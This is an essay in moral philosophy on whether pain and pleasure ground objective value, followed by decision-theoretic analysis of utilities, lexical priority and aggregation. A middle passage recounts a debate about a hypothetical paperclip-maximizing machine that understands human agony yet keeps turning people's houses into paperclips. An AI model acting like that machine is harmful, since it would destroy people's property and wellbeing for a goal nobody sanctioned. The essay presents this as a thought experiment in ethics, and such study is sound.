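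On this theory value depends on minds, since a universe of bare rock would contain nothing good or bad, but it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. If a woman believes her church's teaching that toothache is a blessing, her toothache is still bad. Hewitt counts a theory as realist if something other than our normative judgements makes those judgements true or false. She uses "judgement" broadly, to include attitudes people show in their behaviour but never put into words. So if the toothache is bad only because the woman dislikes it, its badness may depend on a judgement in this broad sense.

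Moore's open question argument threatens step 3, because people can understand the word "pleasure" and still wonder whether pleasure is good. Hewitt offers two explanations. People may be wondering whether a pleasure is good all things considered, which depends on its effects as well as on how it feels. They may also associate pleasure with something good or bad and mistake this for a property of the pleasure itself. Both explanations work well for the pleasure of getting drunk, but less well for the pleasure of a sadist, alone on an island, who enjoys imagining other people's agony and will never harm anyone. Even setting effects aside, many people doubt that his pleasure is good.

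Step 1 is also open to doubt, because the pain of a stubbed toe and grief for a friend don't seem to have much in common as feelings. The only quality Sidgwick could find common to all pleasures was that people regard them as desirable. Shelly Kagan has suggested that pleasantness might be like loudness. A trumpet and a thunderclap sound quite different, and loudness isn't an extra sound that accompanies them, but anyone can hear that both are loud. The comparison makes a shared quality easier to believe in. But we can hear that a sound is loud without knowing whether to turn it down, and Hewitt needs a quality that counts against an experience just by being felt.

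### Sinhababu's argument from introspection

Neil Sinhababu, another hedonist, starts from the unreliability of our other moral beliefs. His epistemic argument for hedonism goes roughly as follows:

1. Moral disagreement is widespread and often deep.
2. When two people disagree, at least one of them is mistaken, so there is a great deal of moral error.
3. So the processes that produce most moral beliefs are unreliable.
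4. Introspection of our own experiences is reliable.
5. By introspection, we can recognise that pleasure is good.
6. So the only moral beliefs we should hold are that pleasure is good and whatever follows from it.

He explains step 5 by comparing pleasure with looking at a lemon. Someone who attends to her experience of yellow can notice that it is bright, and in the same way, someone who attends to her pleasure can notice that it is good.

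Relativists will reject step 2, because they think that people with different standards can both be right. Realists have more reason to question step 3. A bathroom scale that gives nonsense readings above 150 kilos may be accurate below that, and the processes behind our moral beliefs may be unreliable for trolley problems but reliable for easier questions. People disagree fiercely about abortion, but hardly anyone disputes that it is wrong to torture a child for fun. Sinhababu's case against ordinary moral beliefs rests on disagreement, so it is weakest where people agree. To challenge the beliefs people share, he would need a different argument, such as an evolutionary debunking argument.

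Introspection is sometimes wrong too. Eric Schwitzgebel, one of the two experimenters behind the trolley studies, argued in 2008 that people are often wrong about their current experience. For example, many people believe they see a wide scene clearly until they stare straight ahead, hold a playing card at the edge of their vision and find they can't identify it. It would be much harder to be wrong about whether one is in agony. But Sinhababu needs introspection to reveal that an experience is good or bad, not only that it is happening.

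Cicero tells a story about the Stoic philosopher Posidonius, who was in severe pain when the Roman general Pompey came to hear him lecture. Posidonius lectured anyway, arguing that only what is honourable is good. Whenever the pain flared, he told it that it was a nuisance but that he would never admit it was an evil. He evidently knew what his pain felt like. If he was wrong to deny that it was bad, either he introspected carelessly or introspection showed him only that it was unpleasant, and he needed a further premise to conclude that it was bad. A hedonist can say that Stoicism distorted his judgement, but a Stoic can say the same of hedonism. In step 3, Sinhababu took this kind of deep disagreement as a sign of unreliability.

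Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion is weaker than hedonism. Someone who can trust only introspection may know that pleasure is good and have no idea whether friendship or knowledge is good too, but that is no reason to deny that they are.

### Whose pain gives whom a reason?

A burned hand can seem to establish that everyone should prevent suffering, but there are three claims here:

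1. My pain is bad for me.
2. Pain is bad for whoever has it.
3. Everyone has reason to prevent pain, whoever has it.

Each of us can check the first claim in our own case. The second generalises from that case. We can't feel other people's pain, but their nerves and brains are much like ours, and they scream, limp and ask for painkillers as we do. It would be strange if pain were bad only when it happened to me. Only the third claim would give us a common goal, and an egoist can accept the first two without accepting it.

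Thomas Nagel defended the third claim in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagines lying in pain in a hospital burn ward. The man in the next bed says he hopes they will both get morphine. Nagel pretends to be baffled. He says he understands why the man wants morphine for himself, but asks what reason the man could have to want Nagel to get some, unless Nagel's groaning bothers him.

Nobody really reacts like this, and Nagel thought that the pain itself explains why. When he thinks of himself as one person among many and ignores the fact that the pain is his, it seems no less dreadful. He also thought that a creature with no idea of itself as one individual among others could recognise that pain is bad. The pain then appears as something awful that should stop, rather than as something bad for Thomas Nagel, and anyone may have reason to stop it.

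This is a serious challenge to the egoist. If he says he has reason to treat his burns because they hurt terribly, we can point out that his neighbour's burns do too. If he says it is because the pain is his, he seems to give oddly little weight to how it feels. But he can give both answers together. A debt gives the person who owes it a reason to repay it, and a larger debt gives a stronger reason. Perhaps pain likewise gives the person who feels it a reason to relieve it, and more intense pain gives a stronger reason.

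Hewitt has less room for this compromise, since she thinks that badness is a quality of the experience itself, so two burns that feel exactly alike are equally bad, whoever has them. She concludes that anyone who pursues something other than the greatest total balance of good experience over bad, for all subjects, arbitrarily ignores some of that goodness and badness. She also argues that believing in realism puts pressure on people's bias towards themselves. That effect may be welcome, but it isn't evidence that realism is true.

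Introspection can't tell a person whether her pain is bad or only bad *for her*, because she has never felt anyone else's. If pain were bad only in relation to its owner, it would feel exactly as it does now. Similarly, a man who has always lived on Earth might find that a stone always weighs six kilos and take this to be a fact about the stone alone. He can't discover by further weighing that it also depends on the planet, because he has only ever weighed things on one. Nagel is right that a person needn't think about herself to feel that her pain is bad, but the badness could still depend on its being hers, just as the stone's weight depends on the Earth even if the man never thinks about the Earth.

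This is also where private evidence stops being shareable. People can each confirm the first claim by the same method, and they can build a good common case for the second by comparing reports, behaviour and brain scans. If someone then asks why a stranger's agony should concern him, the others can only tell him to consider how agony feels, and even if he does so as carefully as they do, he will find only his own pain.

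### Can anyone understand agony and not care?

Commenters on *Decision Theory FAQ*, a post on the website LessWrong, argued at length about whether such a person is ignorant of something. The post's example of a rational agent was Jane, who chooses a hamburger. David Pearce, a British philosopher who advocates using biotechnology to abolish suffering, objected that Jane had discounted a cow's much stronger preference not to have its throat slit. He thought that an ideally rational agent would weigh preferences by their strength, regardless of whose they were. Yudkowsky answered that a powerful machine could care only about paperclips and know exactly how unhappy it was making people without changing what it did.

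Pearce denied that such a machine could be fully intelligent. In *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), a collection of his own comments, he writes that someone who is not profoundly disturbed by torture "simply hasn't understood it", and that "even a paperclipper cannot be indifferent to the experience of agony." He compares the machine to an inventor who is supposedly able to grasp the second law of thermodynamics but is building a perpetual motion machine. If the inventor really grasped the law, he would stop. A paperclip maker consumed by unbearable agony would also stop, so in Pearce's view one that carries on has not understood what it is doing.

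Yudkowsky replied that a machine that can't feel pleasure or pain can still work out everything about happiness that affects how many paperclips it will make, including why Pearce writes papers about how hard happiness is to put into words. Nothing it later learned about happiness would surprise it. If understanding a feeling requires being moved by it, then none of us understands what it is like to be a conscious paperclip maker, since if we did, we would be making paperclips. Pearce also quotes him as saying that when happiness seems desirable in itself, this is "your mind reifying the internal data describing its motivation to do something." In other words, the brain contains something like an instruction to pursue happiness, and because we can't see that it is an instruction, we mistake the motivation it gives us for a feature of happiness.

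Pearce answered that there is more to understanding than prediction. A scientist might predict every movement of a bat and still not know what echolocation is like for the bat. As for the conscious paperclip maker, he doubted that any feeling could make paperclips matter in the way that agony matters. People can become obsessed with objects, but he thought this happens only because the brain's pleasure and pain systems affect how they see those objects. If drugs blocked those systems, a man with a passion for paperclips would find them as dull as everyone else does. But Pearce said he wasn't at all confident he knew what he was talking about when it came to a machine with two separate scales of value.

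He is probably right that a machine that has never felt anything lacks some knowledge. But suppose we give it that knowledge by putting it in agony for an hour. It will presumably want the agony to stop. Afterwards, it can remove the part of itself that felt pain, keep an accurate record of what the hour was like, and go back to turning people's houses into paperclips. It has learned that its own pain was bad for it, but it would need Nagel's step to conclude that it has reason to spare the people in the houses.

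Pearce takes that step by saying that selfishness rests on an illusion. Each of us seems to be at the centre of the universe, but science shows that nobody is. He compares Jane to someone who raids her own pension fund because she can't feel the needs of her older self. He also mentions mirror-touch synaesthetes, who feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else being touched. If we represented every creature's pain as vividly as our own, he argues, we could no more run a slaughterhouse than torture ourselves.

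That may well be true, but it shows how other people's pain could become our own, and we already knew our own pain would move us. A synaesthete who feels pain when he sees a pig in pain could also relieve his own pain by looking away. An egoist can also accept that he is not at the centre of the universe, because he claims only that his reasons depend on his own point of view.

Another commenter argued that a machine that modelled a suffering person in enough detail might contain real suffering. This is possible, but someone else pointed out that the suffering wouldn't affect what the machine did unless it was connected to the parts that choose its actions. Whether a feeling can be disconnected like that is partly an empirical question. In the same discussion, Rob Bensinger asked how far anyone could feel anguish without wanting it to stop.

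### Pain that nobody minds

In 1928 the Viennese doctors Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman with brain damage who seemed to feel pain without minding it. When they pricked her palm, she winced a little, smiled and said that it hurt. Then she laughed and held her hand out further, turning it over so they could prick the other side. They called her condition pain asymbolia. Sixty years later, Marcelo Berthier, Sergio Starkstein and Ramón Leiguarda reported on six more patients, all with damage to the insula, a fold of the cortex. These patients could recognise a painful stimulus but showed little or no distress, and some laughed while the doctors tested them.

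Something similar can happen without brain damage. Doctors have long reported that some patients on morphine say the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. This is weaker evidence, since morphine can also dull the sensation, and these patients may mean that a fainter pain is still there. In 1997, Pierre Rainville and colleagues separated the unpleasantness of pain from its intensity more carefully. They hypnotised volunteers, put their hands in painfully hot water, and suggested that the pain was becoming more or less unpleasant. The volunteers' ratings of unpleasantness changed, but their ratings of intensity hardly did. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex changed with the unpleasantness, while activity in the area that registers touch on the skin did not.

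Yudkowsky claimed that happiness seems desirable because of an instruction to pursue it. Pearce objected in *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* that drugs can apparently produce bliss without desire, and desire without pleasure. Yudkowsky replied that people may want nothing while on heroin, but the thought of the bliss makes them want it again afterwards.

The distinction between liking and wanting comes mainly from the neuroscientist Kent Berridge. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if nobody had fed them, but they still licked their lips when sugar touched their tongues. In other rats, an electric current in the hypothalamus brought on bouts of eating but didn't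 make them lick their lips more when they tasted sugar. Tiny injections of an opioid into certain spots in the brain did make rats lick their lips more. Berridge concluded that liking a reward and wanting it depend on partly different brain systems.

The experimenters could see only the rats' faces, not their feelings. If Berridge is right, though, how good something feels is not simply a matter of how strongly it drives us to act, which gives Pearce some support. But the findings don't settle whether liking is a sensation or an attitude to a sensation, and philosophers disagree about which of these would make pleasure good or pain bad. For the woman who held out her hand, the options are these:

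| What makes an ordinary pain bad? | Was her pain bad? | Does the badness depend on attitudes? |
|---|---|---|
| The sensation | Yes, although she laughed | No |
| A further felt quality of unpleasantness | No, if the quality was missing | No |
| Her disliking the sensation | No, because she didn't dislike it | Disputed |

The sensation of pain alone is probably not what makes suffering bad. If it were, a doctor with one dose of painkiller would have as much reason to give it to a patient who feels pain but doesn't mind it as to a patient who feels the same pain and is begging for the drug.

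Hewitt can adopt the second view, that the woman felt the prick but not the badness that usually comes with it. This fits the experiments on hypnosis well. But Colin Klein interprets asymbolia differently. He points out that such patients often don't react to threats either, for instance when somebody moves as if to hit them. He thinks they have stopped caring about their bodies, and their pains may be much the same as ours. If so, a person can feel everything there is to feel in an ordinary pain and still be quite content. Hewitt would then have to say either that the woman felt the badness and laughed at it, or that the badness was never part of the pain.

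Parfit took the third view. He thought most pains are bad because we dislike how they feel while we are feeling them, and that a sensation we didn't mind would not be bad. Street argues that this concedes the main point to the anti-realist, since the pain is then bad only because of how the creature feeling it reacts. Parfit answered that disliking a sensation is not a judgement about its value, and that people need no reason to dislike a pain, just as they need none to dislike the squeal of chalk.

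Parfit can be right about this without giving up objectivity. A man who dislikes the throbbing of his headache may have no opinion about whether it is bad that people have sensations they dislike, and may not care. If it is bad anyway, his dislike is part of what is bad, but nobody's attitude towards disliked headaches makes it bad. The claim that disliked sensations are bad, whatever anyone thinks about them, is then a moral principle like any other, and the man can't discover it by introspection as he can discover his dislike. A realist who locates the badness in the dislike therefore loses the direct access to value that made pain look like an exception.

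### One life goal among others

Lukas Gloor, an anti-realist, doubts that introspection about pleasure could establish hedonism. He thinks "pleasure is good" can mean two things. One is that pleasure is always unobjectionable, other things being equal, and that people often come to desire it. Hardly anyone denies this, but it doesn't tell us how to live. The other is that we should try to get as much pleasure as we can, that more is always better, and that no state of mind without pleasure is worth wanting for itself. This is a claim about how to treat pleasure in every part of life, and Gloor argues that nobody can learn it from how pleasure feels. He suspects that hedonists' fondness for maximising pleasure feels so natural to them that they mistake it for part of the experience.

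He himself would rather have a short and easy life than work hard to get millions of years of happy life, provided that nobody else was affected. He is willing to work hard for other people and for the relationships that give his life meaning. He doesn't think that he experiences pleasure differently from the hedonists.

Gloor also uses a variation on Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people whatever experiences they would most enjoy. In this version, two lovers who lost each other eleven years ago promised to spend their lives searching, but gave up after ten years, each believing the other was dead. They are now a few kilometres apart, queuing for machines that will give each of them a blissful reunion with a simulated partner. Should someone who knows this tell them? A hedonist has no reason to if the simulated reunion would be at least as enjoyable and would come sooner.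 Many people would run to tell them. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 13% of philosophers said they would enter an experience machine themselves, and 77% said they would not.

Gloor concludes that hedonism is one life goal among others. In his view, a person may adopt it for herself, or may want to help others by giving them as much pleasure as possible, but people who care about other things are making no mistake. His examples support a weaker claim, that well-informed people can know what pleasure is like and not make it their goal. A realist can reply, as with the clever paperclip maker, that what people pursue doesn't settle what they have reason to pursue. But the realist then has to explain why so many careful people get it wrong, and it is not very convincing to say that they have never felt real pleasure or that they confuse means with ends.

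The examples are also less damaging to the claim that suffering is bad. Gloor's lovers live in a world that has solved its problems, and in another of his cases all involuntary suffering has already ended. Someone who refuses to enter the machine isn't expressing doubt that agony is bad. People do accept pain for other goals. A climber may go on with frostbitten fingers, but she would normally prefer to reach the summit without the frostbite.

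So it is much easier to believe that everyone has some reason to prevent agony than that everyone has reason to maximise pleasure. But the first claim doesn't make the absence of suffering anyone's only goal, or even their main one. A planet of bare rock contains no suffering, but few people would think we had achieved our goal if the Earth became like that, even painlessly.

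## Can a very large utility make one goal outweigh every other?

Suppose a woman thinks everyone has some reason to prevent agony, and wants to show that this reason outweighs all others. She might give the end of all agony a utility of 1,000,000 and everything else a utility of 1 or less. Whether this supports her claim depends on where the numbers come from.

### Numbers from gambles

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived utilities from preferences between gambles. They proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences fit a utility function if they meet four conditions:

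1. Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
3. Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that she likes exactly as much as getting B for certain.
4. Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that offers some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

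Given these conditions, there is a function u that assigns a number to each outcome, and she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. For a gamble that leads to outcomes o<sub>1</sub>, ..., o<sub>n</sub> with probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, ..., p<sub>n</sub>, that is:

EU = p<sub>1</sub>u(o<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>u(o<sub>2</sub>) + ... + p<sub>n</sub>u(o<sub>n</sub>)

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to assign utilities. You prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. You are indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok must get 3/4. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok must get 4. Both sets of numbers represent the same preferences, and multiplying the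 first set by 4 and adding 1 gives the second. In general, u and u' represent the same preferences between gambles whenever u' = au + b, where a is positive. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, which is why it makes no sense to call 20 degrees twice as hot as 10.

Philosophers dispute all four conditions. One question in the encyclopedia is whether an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. In a well-known defence of transitivity, a man who would swap A for B and B for C, but prefers A to C, will pay a little to swap C back for A. He then has what he started with and less money. Another entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four major challenges to expected utility theory, including goods that people can't compare and aversion to risk. We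 can assume for now that the conditions are right, since this is the most favourable case for arguing from utilities.

### What a million means

Take three outcomes:

- Agony continues and the woman gets a stale biscuit (0).
- Agony continues and she gets a fresh biscuit (1).
- Agony ends and she gets a stale biscuit (1,000,000).

Someone offers her a choice between a guaranteed fresh biscuit and a machine that ends all agony with probability p and otherwise dispenses a stale biscuit. The machine's expected utility is p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 0, which equals the fresh biscuit's utility of 1 when p is one in a million.

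So the large number means only that she would swap the fresh biscuit for a one-in-a-million chance of ending agony. We could divide all three numbers by a million to get 0, 0.000001 and 1, or subtract 1 from each to get −1, 0 and 999,999. All that stays the same is that the gap between the bottom and the top is a million times the gap between the bottom and the middle.

She can't cite the million as her reason for making the swap, since we assigned the million because she would make it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

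The million represents how highly an agent ranks an outcome, not a huge amount of satisfaction, which might have been a reason to pursue it. *VNM expected utility theory*, an essay on how to interpret the theorem, warns against confusing this kind of utility with Jeremy Bentham's, which was a quantity of pleasure. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates the difference with a philosopher who claims that everyone is selfish. When someone mentions a mother who died pushing her son out of the path of a truck, he answers that she must have acted for the feeling of importance she attached to her choice. Yudkowsky replies that the philosopher has confused the expected utility of her action with the utility of its outcomes. The outcome she ranked highly was her son being alive, though she would not be there to enjoy it.

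### Subtracting K

We can turn the woman into someone who hates the end of agony, without making her any less coherent. Let u be any utility function and G any goal. Choose a number K and define a new function v:

- v(o) = u(o) − K if G is achieved in outcome o
- v(o) = u(o) if it isn't

With K at 2,000,000 and the end of agony as G, her utilities change as follows:

| Outcome | u | v |
|---|---|---|
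| Agony continues, stale biscuit | 0 | 0 |
| Agony continues, fresh biscuit | 1 | 1 |
| Agony ends, stale biscuit | 1,000,000 | −1,000,000 |
| Agony ends, fresh biscuit | 1,000,001 | −999,999 |

An agent with the new function still likes fresh biscuits more than stale ones, but would rather have a stale biscuit in a world full of agony than anything in a world without agony. Her preferences meet all four conditions, because the converse of the theorem is also true. Anyone who maximises the expected value of some function of outcomes has complete, transitive, continuous and independent preferences, whatever the function is. None of the conditions depends on what the outcomes are.

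Take a utility function u and subtract a constant K from the utility of every outcome in which a goal G is achieved. If K is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest values of u, every outcome in which G is achieved will rank below every outcome in which it isn't. (If u has no highest or lowest value, we can first squeeze its values between 0 and 1 while keeping their order, which changes some preferences between gambles, and then subtract 2.) Adding K instead ranks the outcomes that achieve G above all others. The same method works whether the goal is knowledge, justice or paperclips. So for every goal, there is a coherent agent who would sacrifice everything else to achieve it, and another who would do the same to prevent it.

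Some goals may still be objectively desirable. The second agent may be coherent but badly mistaken about what is worth wanting. Parfit would say so, while Street would grant only that such an agent seems strange to us. Even if the agent is mistaken, it doesn't violate the four conditions. A realist can also hold that outcomes have objective values measurable on a scale like u, and that the end of agony scores a million on it. The number would then represent how desirable that outcome is, but the realist would need an argument for this, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

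If she tries to strengthen the conditions until they exclude bad goals, an agent can usually still avoid the charge of incoherence by describing the outcomes in more detail. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, somebody compares cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by beauty, and their preferences form a circle. The philosopher John Broome would answer that if the alternative on offer affects how good a car is for that person, the description of the car should include it. "A when C is the alternative" and "A when B is the alternative" are then different outcomes, and the circle disappears. We can still call the preferences incoherent only if we insist that this difference is not worth caring about, which is already a judgement about what is desirable.

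### Refusing every gamble

A goal with a utility of a million outweighs one biscuit, but two million biscuits might outweigh the goal. Someone who thinks preventing agony should come first may want to give that goal lexical priority, which means that no amount of anything else could make up for even the smallest loss to it. Can a coherent agent have such a goal?

Not if her preferences are continuous. Let C be a life that ends in agony, B a pleasant life, and A the same pleasant life with one extra biscuit. By continuity, there is some probability p, less than 1, at which she is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives her A with probability p and C otherwise. If C has a utility of −N, B of 0 and A of 1, she is indifferent when:

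p × 1 − (1 − p) × N = 0, so p = N / (N + 1)

If N is a million, she will risk agony for a biscuit once the risk is below about one in a million. A larger N lowers the acceptable risk, but no finite N makes it zero. An agent who gave lexical priority to avoiding agony would instead refuse the biscuit at any risk above zero.

In *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson discusses the common intuition that a social planner could reasonably refuse to accept any risk of human extinction just so that one person could live an additional minute of happy life. The usual reply is that we take comparable risks all the time. For example, someone who drops a £5 note may go back across the road for it, at some risk of being killed by a car. But Stefánsson points out that people's willingness to take such risks doesn't show that it would be irrational to refuse them.

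He then looks for a compromise in which outcomes are ranked from worst to best and continuity holds only between neighbouring ranks. An agent will then risk dropping one rank for a good enough chance of rising one. This seems to let her refuse to risk a catastrophe for a trivial gain. But suppose she also accepts that whenever the bad outcome in a gamble gets one rank worse, some increase in the chance of the good outcome would exactly compensate. We can then lower the bad outcome one rank at a time, raising the chance of the good one at each step, until the bad outcome is the worst possible. If her indifference is transitive, she must be willing to risk the catastrophe to rise a single rank.

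To keep the intuition, Stefánsson suggests that both principles stop applying where outcomes become catastrophic. An agent on a ladder of ten rungs, with only the bottom one catastrophic, might then risk the bottom to get from the third rung to the tenth but never to get from the ninth to the tenth. Her preferences are consistent, but she will risk falling to the rung just above the catastrophe for a small gain and won't risk falling one rung further, and it may be hard to explain why that one step makes such a difference. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, examine a similar argument by Larry Temkin, which seems to show that we should give up transitivity. They suspect that the assumption of continuity between neighbouring outcomes is more likely to be wrong.

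An agent who gives up continuity can keep the other three conditions, but a single number for each outcome no longer describes her preferences. The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that we can use ordered lists instead. Suppose the first number in a list is the chance of avoiding agony and the second is the expected number of biscuits:

- The safe option: (1, 0)
- The risky option: (0.999999999, 1,000,000)

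The agent compares the first numbers and looks at the second only if the first are equal, as in alphabetical order. So she chooses the safe option and gets no biscuits.

A problem with these lists is that the first numbers will hardly ever be exactly equal, because almost everything we do slightly changes somebody's chance of ending up in agony. An agent who used the lists consistently would therefore almost never choose anything for the sake of biscuits, or of friendship, music or knowledge if those also came second. The lists also don't determine what comes first, so another agent could put paperclips there and use agony only to break ties.

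### Running out of value

Bounded utility gives a goal some of this protection without breaking any of the four conditions. Suppose the first biscuit is worth 1 to an agent, the second 1/2, the third 1/4, and so on. The total stays below 2 however many she gets. If avoiding agony is worth 10 to her, she would not accept certain agony for any number of biscuits.

She would still take small risks. A 1% risk of agony lowers her expected utility by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, much less than the first biscuit adds. So she can believe that no quantity of biscuits makes up for agony and still think it is sometimes sensible to cross the road for one. This is probably closer to what most people think than lexical priority.

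A limit on all her utilities also limits how far any one goal can outweigh the rest. If her worst outcome has a utility of 0, a fresh biscuit has 1, and nothing can exceed 1,000, then she should not give up the biscuit for a gamble that offers less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of some other outcome, however good, and otherwise leaves her with the worst. But which goals are near the limit is again up to the agent.

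### Higher pleasures and mild headaches

Mill thought that some pleasures are better in quality than others. His test was to ask people who know both. If they would not give up one pleasure for "any quantity of the other pleasure which their nature is capable of", it is the higher one. The test is weaker than it looks, because humans can experience only a limited amount of any pleasure. Someone might refuse to give up poetry for all the sunbathing that fits into a human life, but give it up for a million years of sunbathing if she could live that long.

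Philosophers have made similar claims without the limit. Knutsson (2021), in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, cites Noah Lemos, who ranks a million excellent human lives above a few seconds of pleasure for each of any number of worm-like creatures. Many people also think that enough torture is worse than any number of mild headaches. For someone who wants to rank preventing agony above creating happiness, the relevant claim compares bad things with good things. Knutsson formulates it elsewhere as the view that some amount of a bad thing is worse than any amount of a good thing is good. The bad thing might be all the horrors in the world's war zones and torture chambers.

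The main objection to such views is the spectrum argument, which Knutsson calls a sequence argument. Put these in order:

1. Torture
2. A terrible disease
3. A less serious disease
4. Severe headaches
5. Moderate headaches
6. Mild headaches

It seems that for any amount of one item, a large enough amount of the next would be at least as bad. If it takes a thousand times as much, then a year of torture is no worse than a thousand years of the terrible disease, spread over many people, which is no worse than a million years of the less serious one. After five steps we reach 10<sup>15</sup> years of mild headaches, which by transitivity are at least as bad as the year of torture. Anyone who denies this has to say that at some step, enough of one item is worse than any amount of the next. If a step looks large enough for that, we can put more items in between, until neighbouring pains are almost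 indistinguishable.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, in *Millian Superiorities*, showed that the argument is partly right. They distinguish two relations between goods, which for pains come out like this:

- One pain is strongly worse than another if a single instance of it is worse than any number of the other.
- It is weakly worse if some number of instances of it is worse than any number of the other.

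They then give an artificial example in which each further item of the same kind counts half as much as the one before. Here it is with their figures applied to three pains:

| | Badness of one | Badness of two | Badness of three | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pain | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| Second pain | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Third pain | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One instance of the first pain (5) is worse than any number of instances of the third, whose total never reaches 4. Yet three instances of the second are worse than one of the first, and three of the third are worse than one of the second. So the first pain is strongly worse than the third, although no pain is strongly worse than its neighbour. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* uses this result to defend lexical views against the common objection that they require a sudden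 break.

But two instances of the first pain (7.5) are worse than any number of the second, so the first pain is weakly worse than its neighbour. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if the ordering is complete and transitive, and the first item in a finite sequence is even weakly worse than the last, then some item must be weakly worse than the next. They disagreed about what to conclude. One option is that enormous differences in value between such things don't exist. The other is that a pain can be only slightly worse than its neighbour and still be weakly worse than it.

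Their example also depends on each headache counting for less the more headaches there are. That is more plausible for biscuits, which people get tired of, than for headaches that belong to different people. The billionth person's headache hurts as much as the first person's, and it is hard to see why it should matter less because many strangers have one too. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that if replacing one part of a whole with something at least as bad always makes the whole at least as bad, the strong kind of break returns. A defender of lexical priority therefore has to accept either a sudden break or the view that a person's pain matters less when more people are in pain.

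Knutsson offers another reply to the spectrum argument, which assumes that "this is worse than that" is either true or false. He uses many-valued logic, in which a statement can be true to some degree between 0 and 1. When a man who is going bald loses one more hair, "he is bald" may become slightly truer, and comparisons of pains may change gradually in the same way. Knutsson constructs a model with three bads in which it is true to degree 0.7 that enough of the first is worse than any amount of the third, but the same claim about the first and second, or about the second and third, is true only to degree 0.5.

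Whether degrees of truth block the spectrum argument depends on which version of transitivity we accept. A strong version requires "A is at least as bad as C" to be at least as true as the less true of "A is at least as bad as B" and "B is at least as bad as C". The spectrum argument survives under this version, since some neighbouring claim must be at least as true as the claim about the two ends. It fails under certain weaker versions. Knutsson finds most of the strong versions intuitively problematic, but he leaves open what degrees of truth are, and whether long sequences would still force some neighbouring claim to be implausibly close to true. It is also unclear how to act on a claim that is only partly true. A health minister who must fund either a treatment for a few people in agony or headache pills for millions needs a further rule that turns a degree of truth, such as 0.7, into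 a decision.

### The same preferences, a different winner

So far there has been only one agent. A town now has to choose between a swimming pool, which Ann prefers, and a library, which Ben prefers, and the council decides to pick whichever has the greater total utility. It starts with the numbers in the first two columns:

| | Ann | Ben | Total | Total after multiplying Ann's numbers by 1,000,000 |
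|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Library | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The library wins by 3 to 1. But multiplying all Ann's utilities by a million changes none of her preferences, including those between gambles, and now the pool wins easily. Nothing about Ann is different. As Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, notes, u and 2u represent the same preferences equally well, but 2u counts for more in a sum. (Adding a constant to Ann's numbers would do no harm, because it would raise both totals equally.)

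The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with its example of two holidaymakers. They may rank every destination, and every lottery between destinations, the same way. Yet for one the options may range from a living hell to a dream come true, and for the other from bad to quite bad. We can't tell from their preferences alone which is which. So when someone says that a goal has a utility of a million for her and therefore outweighs what everyone else wants, she is assuming a common unit that the theorem doesn't supply.

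### The utility monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more utility from any sacrifice than the people making it lose. Suppose a slice of cake would give any of ten people 1 unit of utility but would give the monster 100, however many slices it had already eaten. To maximise total utility, we would have to give the monster all the cake, then everything else we own, and finally ourselves. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism.

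The monster may be an ordinary cake lover whose numbers somebody has multiplied by 100. Then it has no special claim to the cake, because we could multiply the other ten people's numbers by 1,000 and describe everyone's preferences just as accurately. The example threatens utilitarians only if the 100 stands for something in the monster's mind, such as a pleasure a hundred times as great as anybody else's. Parfit replied that we can't really imagine a life good enough to justify leaving everyone else in misery, so we shouldn't put much trust in our reaction to it. He is right that such a life is hard to imagine, but the arithmetic still applies if one is possible.

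### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi seemed to provide a way to add utilities without assuming a common unit in advance. His theorem of 1955 has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
2. The preferences we adopt on behalf of society meet them too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is society.

He proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant. With two people:

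W = w<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>u<sub>2</sub> + c

By the third premise, society's ranking can depend only on Ann's and Ben's utilities. Since society, like Ann and Ben, evaluates gambles by expected utility, its utility has to change in proportion to theirs. If society also prefers whatever one of them prefers and the other doesn't mind, the weights on their utilities are positive.

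The theorem derives a lot from modest premises, but it leaves the weights open. If we multiply Ann's utilities by a million, we can divide her weight by a million and society's choices will stay the same. But someone who wants the pool to win can instead leave her weight unchanged. To call the result utilitarian, we need weights that treat Ann's and Ben's interests equally, and to choose those weights we must already know how to compare their interests.

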